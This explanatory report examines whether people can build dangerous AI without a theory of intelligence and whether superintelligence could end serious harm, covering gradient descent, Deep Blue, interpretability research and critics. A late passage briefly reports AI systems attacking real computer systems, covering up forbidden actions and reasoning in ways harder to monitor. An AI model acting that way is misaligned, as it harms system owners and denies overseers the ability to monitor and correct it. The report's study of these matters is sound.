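# Can people build dangerous AI without understanding intelligence, and is superintelligence a utopian fantasy?

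## What are the two claims, and what would it mean to understand intelligence?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do work that takes intelligence when people do it, such as holding a conversation, proving a theorem or planning a journey. Researchers have never agreed on what intelligence is, but the machines have still improved very fast. This has led to a dispute about whether people must understand intelligence before they can build a machine that endangers them. It has also led to a dispute about the hope that a machine far more intelligent than any person would end disease, poverty, violence and the other serious harms of human life.

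Most current AI runs on neural networks. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units that loosely imitate brain cells. Each connection has an adjustable strength, called its weight, and the weights determine what the network does. Developers set the weights with a training method called gradient descent, not by hand. This method repeatedly changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the network's errors on a vast number of examples. A large language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text and then train further to answer questions, reason and act. An AI system is the finished product, which combines one or more models with the software around them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is the system people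 use. An agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps, such as running code or using websites, to finish a task with little human supervision.

AI systems can now do much more than the chatbots of 2023. By early 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the leading systems passed licensing exams in law and medicine and answered doctoral-level science questions as well as specialists, though they still failed at some basic tasks. As of December 2026, AI agents often complete software jobs that would take a skilled programmer a day or more, and AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026), which came out of a scientific meeting in May, reports that autonomous agents are increasingly capable and widely deployed, and that safety incidents are affecting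 millions of users.

Superintelligence is more than this. The usual definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998): an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". The fields include scientific creativity, wisdom and social ability. Bostrom leaves open what such an intellect is made of and whether it is conscious. He excludes companies and the scientific community, which outdo any individual at many tasks, because they are not intellects and do much worse than a single brain at other tasks. The scientific community cannot hold a live conversation, for example. A machine that surpassed everyone at mathematics but had no social skill would not qualify either, because the definition covers practically every field.

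### The two claims

Claim 1: people can build machines that threaten them while still lacking a theory of intelligence. The argument for it has three premises.

1. Developers have already built very capable AI without a theory of intelligence, because gradient descent does not require one.
2. Natural selection produced human intelligence without understanding anything, so understanding is not a precondition for producing intelligence.
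3. Machines that people build in this way can become capable enough to do people serious harm.

Premises 1 and 2 come from *What makes you think people can build superhuman AI*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares use them to argue that people can build AI that surpasses humans. Claim 1 requires less, because a machine may be dangerous well before it surpasses humans. Premise 1 describes a record of success, which may not continue. Premise 2 shows that understanding is not necessary in principle, but natural selection had a whole planet and an enormous span of time, so its success does not settle what a company can do with a data centre. Most of the dispute is therefore about premise 3 and how far the success in premise 1 will continue.

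The second claim is that the hope for a superintelligence that would rid the world of harm has no foundation. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a chapter for a forthcoming book on AI ethics, makes the fullest case for a similar claim, and its argument reduces to four premises.

1. Intelligence varies along many dimensions, so a machine with "more intelligence" need not be better at the things that human problems require.
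2. Nobody knows how to build a machine that excels along all the dimensions, and a more limited machine may lack exactly the abilities that matter.
3. Problems such as poverty and climate change persist partly because many parties would have to act against their own short-term interests. A remedy has to work, be morally acceptable to everyone and arrive in time, and there may be no such remedy.
4. A machine that could find remedies beyond human reach would need the freedom to set its own goals, and it could then set goals that are bad for people.

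Claim 2 is about what people have reason to believe. The chapter accepts that an all-round superintelligence is logically possible and that a lesser one might find a cheap solution to climate change. But it rejects the proposal that people should accept known risks now, such as the extra energy and water that AI development consumes, in return for rescue later. Claim 2 also concerns the strongest form of the hope, a world without serious harm. A superintelligence that cured most cancers but did not reduce war or poverty would be an enormous benefit, but it would not refute claim 2.

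The two claims do not contradict each other. Claim 1 concerns what people can build, and claim 2 concerns what a superintelligence would achieve if they built one. A machine might be able to shut down a country's electricity supply without being able to work out how to end the country's poverty. But the arguments for the two claims conflict somewhat. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* doubts that fluency in language will carry over to social skill or scientific creativity, partly because no theory gives a reason to expect it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in effect that AI capabilities have never depended on having a theory first. Anyone who holds both claims cannot argue for claim 2 simply from the fact that intelligence is poorly understood, because under claim 1 that fact is no obstacle to building dangerous AI.

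### How large a threat

A threat is a capacity to cause serious harm, and "serious" covers a very wide range. The examples in the first four rows below come from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

| Scale | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Local: one person or organisation | Invented facts, faulty code or misleading advice that someone acts on | Well documented |
| Widespread: many people or institutions | Cyberattacks with AI assistance | Documented; criminals and attackers with links to states already use AI |
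| Mass-casualty | A biological or chemical weapon that AI helped to develop | Uncertain; in 2025 several developers could not rule out that new models would help novices |
| Global loss of control | AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it | Experiments, modelling and theory; the experts judged the systems of early 2026 incapable of it |
| Extinction | A superintelligence that kills everyone | Argument about machines that do not yet exist |

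Claim 1 hardly needs defending at the local and widespread levels, since AI has already caused harm at both without anyone having a theory of intelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares have the bottom row in mind. A fraud or a hacked database can establish claim 1 but lends very little support to their forecast of extinction, so claim 1 can be true even if that forecast is wrong. Harm can also happen in different ways. A person may misuse a machine that works perfectly, a machine may fail, or it may pursue something its makers never intended, which researchers call misalignment.

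### Five meanings of "understanding intelligence"

"Understanding intelligence" can mean having an agreed definition of it, a way to measure it, a theory of how minds in general work, an account of how one particular machine works, or the ability to predict what that machine will do. People can have some of these without the others, and much confusion comes from switching between these meanings.

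*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) notes that researchers have proposed several definitions of intelligence, but none has won wide agreement and most are impractical to test. One of the best known, from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. This may be too narrow, because programs that generate images often have no clearly marked environment to act in, as *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) points out. It may also be too broad, since *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* observes that a definition that requires only goals and the pursuit of them would count amoebas and even thermostats as intelligent. This report uses a working definition close to Legg and Hutter's: intelligence is the ability to solve problems and reach goals across varied situations.

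The word "intelligence" is unlikely to get a much more precise definition soon. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contrasts it with mass and charge, which have a settled role in physics that "intelligence" does not have in AI. Disputes over whether a machine "understands" often come down to which criteria each side started with, and no experiment will resolve those disputes. Even without a settled definition, people have built machines that can converse, write programs and prove theorems. This counts, at least in part, against the earlier view that not knowing what "intelligence" means hampers the design of general AI, which appeared in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, a review of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

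A measure of intelligence would show how much a machine has and whether it has more than another. In *Warning! Intelligence Not Included*, the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo (2017) argued that we can make little progress in discussing the perils of superintelligence without such a measure, and that intelligence is a bundle of behavioural features with no gold standard. Developers have benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, but a good score can hide unreliable behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study of language models trained further to sound warm. Their rate of errors, such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Poor measurement makes it hard to foresee a dangerous machine, but it doesn't prevent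 anyone from building one.

Claim 1 is about the lack of a general theory of minds, meaning principles that would explain why some arrangements of parts, in brains or computers, can solve problems and others cannot. Yudkowsky and Soares think that such a theory is possible but that nobody is close to having one. In *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, they compare today's AI to alchemy before chemistry. As evidence that there are general principles to find, they point out that humans designed nuclear reactors with much the same brains that earlier humans used to chip handaxes. If every task had needed its own specialised organ, in the way that bees can build hives but not dams, there might be no such principles.

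They also point to existing fragments of a theory. One is the Solomonoff prior, which gives a hypothesis more weight the shorter the computer program that expresses it. Another is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is under two rival hypotheses. These are exact answers to old questions about what makes an explanation simple and what makes evidence favour it. They do not explain how a brain or a large language model arrives at its explanations in practice.

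### Deep Blue and the large language model

The remaining two meanings concern a single machine and are easiest to see in Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by 3.5 games to 2.5. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) describe in *Deep Blue* how they built it. The machine searched through possible continuations of the game, averaging 126 million positions a second in its longer searches, and gave each position it evaluated a score. The score was essentially a sum of values for about 8,000 features that the chips could recognise. One group of features dealt with rooks, including whether an enemy pawn stood on the rook's file, what blocked the way, and how close the file was to the centre. The team created or tuned the large majority of features and values by hand. Automated tools helped in two places, by finding features that needed rethinking and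 by correcting the values for the pawns that shelter a king, which the team had set too low.

Deep Blue's makers could explain what any line of its code was for, but they could not so easily explain its moves. In John Horgan's *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*, an interview after an earlier match in 1996, Campbell said one move was hard to explain because it came from a search of some 20 billion moves. Hsu added that the same program on the same hardware might play differently from the same position, because hundreds of processors shared the work and small timing differences changed the result. Two decades later, in CIO's *Twenty years after Deep Blue*, Campbell said the machine had no useful way to describe exactly why it made a move.

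The account of the code still had practical value. At the end of the first game in 1997, Deep Blue played a random and very bad move. The team knew of a bug that could cause this when the machine ran out of time in a certain way, and they had prevented four of the five ways it could occur. They prevented the fifth after the second game.

The makers of a large language model know its training procedure and the layout of its network, and they can read every weight, but they don't know what most of the weights do. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers often cannot trace how an input leads to an output because there are billions or trillions of weights and the network spreads information across many units at once. Interpretability, the research that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal workings, relies on large simplifications and can mislead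 people who use it carelessly. Yudkowsky and Soares add that the machinery behind one behaviour might be spread across a thousand places, so there may be no short and complete description of it. A programmer who wants to remove a fault therefore has no specific route to close, as there was with Deep Blue's fifth route.

Someone can predict a system's behaviour without being able to explain it, or the reverse. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) expected that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant" of what went on inside it but could still, to some extent, predict its behaviour. This describes language models fairly well. Anyone who uses one can predict that a question in French will probably get an answer in French, without knowing anything about the model's weights. But developers cannot always make the predictions that matter most, such as which behaviours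 will appear in a newly trained model, or give a measured guarantee that the model will avoid a harmful one.

Turing also described the opposite case, a small program he had written for the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next one. He could read the whole program, while an observer would see only replies that revealed almost nothing about it.

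Deep Blue's makers could explain almost completely how their machine worked, but they could only partly predict its play. They also had no theory of minds, and they beat the world champion with a method that didn't require one. Hoane told Horgan that the techniques meant to mimic human judgment had "failed miserably", and that the team still had no idea how to mimic it.

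## How can people build a machine they do not understand?

Deep Blue's makers set the value of most chess features by hand. The makers of a language model instead use a training program, which repeatedly adjusts the network's weights until the network's errors are small. A network with a single weight is enough to show how this adjustment works.

### Gradient descent with one weight

Suppose a network predicts a number by multiplying its input, x, by its only weight, w. The training data has one example, in which x is 2 and the right answer is 6. The weight starts at 1, so the first prediction is 2, which is too low by 4. A common way to score a numerical prediction is to square the error, which here gives 16.

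To find which way to move w, the training program calculates the slope of the squared error, meaning how fast the squared error rises or falls as w increases. By calculus, the slope is 2 × (prediction − target) × x, which here is 2 × (−4) × 2 = −16. The minus sign means that a larger w would give a smaller error. The program multiplies the slope by a small number called the step size, here 0.1, and subtracts the result from w. The new weight is 1 − 0.1 × (−16) = 2.6.

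| | w | Prediction | Squared error | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 2 | 16 | −16 |
| After one step | 2.6 | 5.2 | 0.64 | −3.2 |
| After two steps | 2.92 | 5.84 | 0.0256 | −0.64 |

Further steps would bring w ever closer to 3. With a step size of 0.3, however, the first step would move w to 5.8 and raise the squared error to 31.36, and every later step would raise it further. Developers of real networks find a good step size largely through trial and experience.

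The calculation does not depend on what w stands for. It could be the price of a kilo of apples, if two kilos cost 6 euros, or the speed of a walker who covers 6 kilometres in two hours. The steps and the answer would be the same, and the person running the program would need to know nothing about apples or walking.

The program can also arrive at an answer that nobody had in mind. If the network has a second weight, b, its prediction becomes w × x + b. Many pairs of weights (w, b) then fit the example, such as (3, 0) and (0, 6). If training starts at (1, 0), a single step of gradient descent gives (2.6, 0.8). That pair predicts exactly 6, so the error is zero and training stops. But for ten kilos of apples, it predicts 26.8 euros, while (3, 0) predicts 30 and (0, 6) predicts 6. A perfect score on the training example therefore doesn't show which of these predictions the network will make.

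### From one weight to billions

A language model's first and longest stage of training works the same way, except that the examples are stretches of real text and the target is the next word or piece of a word. The network assigns a probability to every possible continuation. The lower the probability it gave to the actual continuation, the larger the error. An algorithm called backpropagation works back through the network from the error and calculates the slope for every weight in one pass. The training program then adjusts every weight slightly and moves on to the next batch of text. A full run covers trillions of words.

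A weight in such a network has no label like "price per kilo". Its effect depends on billions of other weights, and the training program calculates only a slope for it. Nobody could keep track of the weights by hand either, since looking at 100 billion of them, at one per second day and night, would take more than 3,000 years.

Developers still make many decisions, including how the network's layers connect, which text to train on and how long to train. In May 2023, the host of a talk asked Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, whether ChatGPT had ever surprised him by working better than expected. Sutskever said it had, because OpenAI had built "a process which builds the thing", according to a transcript that VentureBeat quoted. He called the result so mysterious that one could study it for years.

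Even the theory of the process has a gap. In the talk *Optimization Challenges in Deep Learning*, the computer scientist Benjamin Recht pointed out that large networks can easily fit completely random data. Such a network could simply memorise its training examples and learn nothing that applies to new ones. In practice large networks often do well on new examples, and developers came to rely on this long before anyone could explain it. Recht concluded that traditional learning theory fails to explain this success.

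A model trained only to predict text will continue a document whether or not the continuation is useful to the reader. So developers train it further, usually starting with examples of good answers to questions. Then they have people, or other models, compare pairs of answers, and adjust the weights to make the preferred kind more likely. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the result, so the model can make many attempts while the training program reinforces whatever led to the successful ones. Developers can train a model this way without anyone knowing how to find a solution, as long as they can check one.

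The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent progress to these later stages and to inference-time scaling, in which a model uses more computing power to write out intermediate steps before its final answer. The gains have been especially large on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science. The resulting abilities are uneven in ways a designer would not have chosen. Systems that answered expert-level science questions in early 2026 still struggled to count the objects in a picture or to recover from basic errors in a long piece of work.

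### What natural selection shows

Yudkowsky and Soares argue from this record in If Anyone Builds It, writing that attempts to understand intelligence led to years of dead ends and that the field then advanced by finding ways to "grow" AIs instead. They also argue from natural selection that understanding intelligence isn't necessary to build it, though they allow that it may be helpful in practice.

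This argument is logically sound, but it leaves open how much searching a company would have to pay for. Life has existed for more than three and a half billion years, and animals with brains for over half a billion, but only one lineage has built computers.

People can't use their own existence to estimate the odds either. Even if blind search produced a technological species on only one planet in a trillion, each of those species would look back on the same kind of history that people do. Crows and octopuses are somewhat better evidence. They evolved considerable problem-solving ability separately from the apes, which suggests that at least the earlier stages of intelligence were not a fluke.

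Gradient descent also searches far more efficiently than natural selection does. In 1950 Turing called the survival of the fittest "a slow method for measuring advantages" and thought an experimenter could do better, because someone who traced the cause of a weakness could probably think of a change to correct it. Gradient descent gets much of this benefit without anyone tracing a cause, since the slope gives a direction for every weight at once. In a network with a billion weights, a small random change to all of them alters the error only about one forty-thousandth as much, on average, as a change of the same size along the slope, and half of the random changes make the error larger. Language models also have an advantage that evolution lacked, because they learn from text written by people who were already intelligent.

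Other differences favour evolution. It acted on whole animals in the real world over whole lifetimes, and it could improve any ability that helped them leave descendants. A training program can improve only what it can score. It is easy to score a proof or the next word in a document, but much harder to score good judgment about a decision whose results will take twenty years to appear.

It isn't obvious which part of AI development corresponds to evolution. Turing proposed building a machine like a child's mind and then educating it. He compared the structure of the child machine to hereditary material, changes in that structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. He treated education as a separate process. By that division, gradient descent corresponds to education, and evolution corresponds to researchers trying out network designs and keeping the ones that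 work. Researchers have reasons for many of the designs they try, so the process that produced today's AI was never as blind as natural selection.

Evolution therefore removes one objection to Yudkowsky and Soares, but it does not show how much AI would cost to build. Evidence about cost has to come from AI itself. Training runs that a large company could afford were enough to produce systems that write software and prove theorems. Neither evolution nor that record shows how much it would cost to produce the abilities that machines still lack.

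### From Turing to Sutton

Turing suggested teaching a machine partly because programming it by hand seemed too slow. He guessed that a machine would need no more than about a billion binary digits of storage to pass for a person in written conversation. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working for fifty years might just finish the job, provided that "nothing went into the wastepaper basket".

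Turing built a simple child machine that learned from rewards and punishments. He taught it a few things, but thought his method too unorthodox to count the experiment as a success. He also saw that the information a pupil receives this way cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments the teacher gives. A child who had to learn a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. Language models avoid much of this limit by training first on text prediction, where every word of the training data provides a correction.

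Turing wrote that someone who uses a computer for calculation wants a clear mental picture of its state at every moment. The teacher of a learning machine has to give this up. Turing thought the teacher would be most ignorant of the machine's state in the later stages of its education, when the child machine had a well-tried design, and he did not present this as a reason to stop. His estimate of the storage required was much too low for the machines people eventually built. A model with 100 billion weights, at 16 binary digits each, takes up more than a thousand times the storage he allowed.

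Yudkowsky (2006) drew a warning from the same ignorance in a draft chapter published two years later as *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008). He describes one path to catastrophe in which researchers keep adding algorithms that work until the combination is intelligent. Nobody deeply understands how it operates, but the researchers believe it will be friendly. Yudkowsky sees the danger in that belief, and writes that not knowing how to build a friendly AI isn't deadly in itself if people are aware that they don't know how.

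The chapter contrasts this with the way engineers work. No general procedure can determine what an arbitrary computer program will do, or even whether it multiplies two numbers correctly. Chip designers can still make chips that multiply reliably because they use only designs they understand. Similarly, a civil engineer only has to design one bridge that will carry a 30-ton lorry, not work out whether any random heap of steel would. Gradient descent loses this advantage because it selects weights for their results, not for how easily people can understand them.

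Yudkowsky used early neural network research as an example of wishful thinking. He wrote that the researchers who expected layered networks to become intelligent through backpropagation were probably closer to alchemists than to civil engineers. Much larger layered networks, still trained with backpropagation, are now the basis of the most capable AI. This supports his view that people might build powerful AI without deep understanding. It also shows that the lack of a good explanation for why a method should work was a poor guide to whether it would.

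In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found the study of learning from rewards, explained why such methods keep outperforming the alternatives. He described a pattern in seventy years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program, which is satisfying and helps at first, but progress then levels off. Eventually a more general method overtakes the program by using much more computation, either to search through possibilities or to learn from data. Sutton thinks this happens because computation becomes exponentially cheaper, but over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, so researchers plan as if they will always have the same amount.

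His examples are chess, the board game Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In the 1970s an American defence research agency ran a speech recognition competition. Entrants that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did more calculation. Neural networks later replaced those methods, using even less built-in knowledge and more data.

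Chess supports Sutton's argument less well than he suggests, because Deep Blue won with hand-made features that contained a good deal of human knowledge. Go is a better example, because the decisive advance came from programs that combined search with learning from games against themselves. Sutton acknowledges that even modern vision networks keep a little built-in knowledge, such as the assumption that an object is the same object wherever it appears in the picture.

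*The Bitter Lesson* generalises from a few fields in which researchers could measure success easily, and such a trend can end. Sutton wants researchers to stop building in what people know about space, objects or other minds, because such things are endlessly complex. Researchers still have to design the methods that search and learn, which he regards as their proper job. So the paper supports the claim that people can build capable machines without a theory of how minds work, but not the claim that they can do it without knowing anything about learning.

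### Inventions that came before their theories

In December 2017, at the field's largest conference, then called NIPS, researchers argued publicly about how much this matters. Ali Rahimi of Google and Recht had won a test-of-time award for a ten-year-old paper, and in the acceptance speech Rahimi said that machine learning had become alchemy. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) describes the complaint that the field was accumulating tricks that worked well in practice but that people understood very poorly. Synced (2017) reported that the remark provoked Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks who then worked at Facebook.

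LeCun, in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, called the comparison to alchemy insulting and wrong. He argued that useful devices have almost always come before the theory that explains them, because theorists prefer simple problems and take up a complicated one only when it has become important in practice. He also thought that insisting on theory had already done damage. Neural networks worked, but they came with no mathematical guarantee that training would settle on a good answer, so the field neglected them for more than ten years in favour of methods that did. He compared this to looking for lost car keys under a street light because the light is better there.

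Rahimi and LeCun disagreed less than the word "alchemy" suggested. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that alchemical methods are important and speed up the work. He wanted simple experiments and theorems about small building blocks, so that newcomers could learn what experts like LeCun knew by intuition. Neither doubted that people were building powerful systems without a theory of why they worked.

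LeCun's historical examples deserve a check, since they carry much of his argument.

| Invention | What its makers could draw on | What came later |
|---|---|---|
| Telescope, 1608 | Three centuries of making spectacles | Kepler's account of how lenses form images (1611); the law of refraction in print (1637) |
| Steam engine, 1712 | Experiments on air pressure and the vacuum | Carnot's theory of heat engines (1824); the laws of thermodynamics (1850s) |
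| Radio, 1890s | Maxwell's theory of electromagnetic waves; Hertz's experiments | Information theory (1948) |
| Aeroplane, 1903 | Newton's mechanics; the builders' own wind-tunnel measurements | A working theory of lift and of wings (1900s and 1910s) |
| Electronic computer, 1940s | Mathematical logic; Turing's theory of computation (1936) | Computer science as a discipline |

The telescope and the steam engine support LeCun well. Spectacle makers combined lenses without a correct law of refraction, and Thomas Newcomen's engine pumped water out of mines for over a century before anyone could explain what limits the work heat can do. Quanta Magazine's *The Uselessness of Useful Knowledge* adds ships, which people built and improved for thousands of years before physicists wrote down the equations of fluid motion in the nineteenth century. Radio is a poor example because James Clerk Maxwell's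 equations implied that radio waves exist about two decades before Heinrich Hertz produced any. The theory that came later was about how much information a signal can carry, which nobody needed to know to send the first one.

The aeroplane is somewhere in between. In 1901 Wilbur and Orville Wright flew a glider that produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated from published tables. They then built a small wind tunnel, tested as many as 200 model wings in it, and found that a standard figure in the lift calculation, which engineers had used for more than a century, was far too high. Their next glider flew well, and the powered aeroplane followed in December 1903. The Wrights had no theory of why a curved wing lifts, but they had measured how the parts behaved and could calculate roughly how the whole aircraft would perform. This is close to what Rahimi was asking for.

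AI developers have some measurements of this kind. They have found that a language model's average error at predicting text falls in a fairly regular way as they add data and computing power, and they use the resulting curves to plan training runs. The curves are little help in predicting which abilities will come with the lower error, whereas the Wrights could predict lift, the number they most cared about. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that how models acquire new capabilities is often difficult to predict, even for their developers, in a passage quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*.

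Thomas Krendl Gilbert, a machine ethicist, rejects the comparison. He told VentureBeat that earlier engineering relied on a natural science that already explained the underlying mechanisms. Engineers can design a dam of any size because theory covers the basic behaviour of water, he argued, but language models are bigger than anyone knows how to investigate. He is right about modern dams and radio, but the table shows that he is wrong about the early telescope and only partly right about the steam engine. His point about size is stronger, because engineers with a theory can predict what will happen when they build something ten times larger than before, while people with only a record of past successes have to build it to find out.

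The atomic bomb is the clearest case of theory coming first. At the end of 1938, chemists in Berlin discovered by accident that uranium atoms can split. By 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two physicists in Britain, had calculated that a fairly small lump of one rare form of uranium would explode. Their estimate of the amount was too low, but it convinced governments that a bomb was practical. The United States then spent about two billion dollars on a weapon that nobody had seen work. Its designers were so sure the uranium bomb would work that they did not set one off as a test before the attack on Hiroshima.

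It is hard to see how anyone could have built a uranium bomb by tinkering. Less than one per cent of natural uranium is the kind a bomb needs, and separating it took enormous factories. A lump below the critical size doesn't produce a small explosion that an inventor could improve on. By contrast, a bad steam engine still pumps some water, and its owner can see whether a change helps. Building without theory works best where partial success is visible and useful. AI has been like this so far, because the error falls gradually during training and each generation of models has been useful enough to fund the next. Some part of general intelligence may be more like the bomb and offer no partial success. Critics who think that building AI without theory must fail need an argument that such a part exists.

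Lists of inventions that came before their theories also leave out the failures. Alchemists tried for centuries to turn other metals into gold and failed because chemical methods don't change one element into another. Physicists did it in the twentieth century with nuclear reactions, but only in tiny amounts and at great expense. The successful inventions show that people can sometimes build things without a theory, but not that a particular goal is achievable.

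It can also be hard to tell whether something works. Windows on Theory, a blog on theoretical computer science, compares cryptography before the mid-twentieth century to alchemy as well. People could use a cipher for years without knowing that an enemy was reading their letters. Similarly, a language model may pass its tests because the testers didn't think to try the things that would make it fail.

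### How much researchers can explain in 2026

If understanding can come after the machine, as it did with the steam engine, it should come from interpretability research. At the end of 2025, the interpretability team at Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, still described its starting point on its home page, *Transformer Circuits Thread*, as the fact that "nobody really knows how [language models] work internally". Researchers have learned a good deal about particular mechanisms, but they are still far from a complete account of any large model.

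The basic difficulty is that a network seems to represent far more concepts than it has neurons, the simple units it is made of. It can do this by spreading each concept over many neurons, so that each neuron takes part in many concepts. Researchers call this superposition. A popular way to separate the concepts is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to describe the activity inside the first using a few "features" from a very long list. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can name, such as a city or a programming error.

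One way to test such a translation is to put it back into the model in place of the original activity and measure how well the model still predicts text. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that doing this for a single layer usually reduced a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Even if the features were readable, they left out much of what the model had learned. The estimate is over two years old and applies to the tools available then.

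In late 2026, Shone and Dunlap returned to studying single neurons and found them easier to interpret than the field had assumed. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* examines what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in the open-weight language model Llama 3.1 is active for two unrelated questions, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel, but it promotes the word "John" for both. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, though those neurons were generally related to the fact.

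*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports similar results from the company Goodfire, which found that removing the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activity in one type of model raised its error by only 2.9 per cent, and that most neurons had a single describable role. Nobody outside the leading laboratories can check whether this holds for their most capable models, because the laboratories keep the designs secret. Even a complete list of what each neuron does would not explain how the neurons work together, just as a list of each worker's tasks would not explain how people at a factory decide what to make.

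The most ambitious aim is to read a network as a programmer reads a program, with a description that holds in every context. Turner, Wu and Batson still call this a hope in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026), where they studied one obstacle in a model with only one layer, while the largest models have dozens or more. Through superposition, a network stores many concepts in limited space, and some connections between them are by-products that do nothing useful or even do harm. Two concepts that never occur together in real text can have a strong connection, and a researcher who reads the weights will mistake it for a mechanism.

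Researchers at Anthropic have had more success with the narrower aim of finding out what a model is ready to put into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) identifies a small set of internal patterns, each of which corresponds to a word. The researchers found these patterns using the Jacobian, a table of slopes that records how small changes in one set of numbers affect another. When a pattern is active, the model can use that concept in its reasoning or report it, even if the word never appears in its answer. Claude can name these concepts when someone asks what it is thinking about, and it can activate one on request. It is much less able to report the rest of its processing.

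The discovery is good evidence that people can build what they don't understand. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) points out that nobody designed or programmed this arrangement. It emerged during training, and Anthropic, which made the model, had to discover it by experiment. The method is clearly limited, because these patterns are a small part of the model's activity and do not describe the much larger volume of automatic processing beneath them.

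Two of the leading interpretability teams have moved away from complete explanation as their main goal. Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to specific safety problems where it could measure results. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar change at Anthropic a year later. The team there had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but it now gives priority to research that could help with safety within about 18 months, such as detecting misaligned behaviour as it happens and finding its cause.

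Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency, and they don't amount to an admission that full understanding is impossible. AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Until now they have learned much of this from the reasoning models write before answering. But Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

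## Is there a reason why general intelligence cannot be built this way?

Developers have made a lot of progress without a theory of minds, but several critics argue that this approach must reach a limit. They usually write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine with the full breadth of a human mind. Some of their arguments imply that nobody can build AGI before understanding minds. Others imply only that today's language models are the wrong kind of machine, and a better kind might also be built without a theory of minds.

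### Creativity and the theory of knowledge

David Deutsch, a physicist at Oxford and a pioneer of quantum computing, is sure that AGI is possible. His essay *Creative Blocks* (abridged version, Oxford Martin School, 2012) argues from what he calls the universality of computation. Given enough time and memory, a general-purpose computer can imitate any physical object as precisely as anyone likes, and a brain is a physical object. But Deutsch wrote that sixty years of work on AGI had produced no progress at all, and he blamed bad philosophy.

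Deutsch thinks people are special because they create new explanations. He follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that nobody can extract a theory from observations. People guess at an explanation and then look for errors in it. If Popper is right, a machine designed to turn experiences, rewards and punishments into ideas rests on a false theory of knowledge. Deutsch compares building one to treating infections by balancing the bodily humours. In a passage from the full essay, quoted in the LessWrong discussion *Creative blocks*, he adds that programmers cannot specify the ability to create explanations the way they specify what other software should do, so they have to get the philosophy right before they can start. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, applies the argument to language models, on the grounds that they remix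 their training text and never originate an explanatory theory.

Even if nobody can specify creativity, it doesn't follow that nobody can build it. Gradient descent and natural selection have both produced abilities that nobody specified. Deutsch's remarks on genetics weaken his argument further. He reasons that humans have creativity and apes do not, so the information for it must fit into the small number of differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. He concludes that a single idea may be all that is missing. But if the missing piece is that small, a search might find it. Deutsch could reply that no score rises as the search gets closer, in which case creativity would be like the uranium bomb, with no partial success to build on. The essay asserts that creativity differs in kind from every other ability, which is not quite the same claim.

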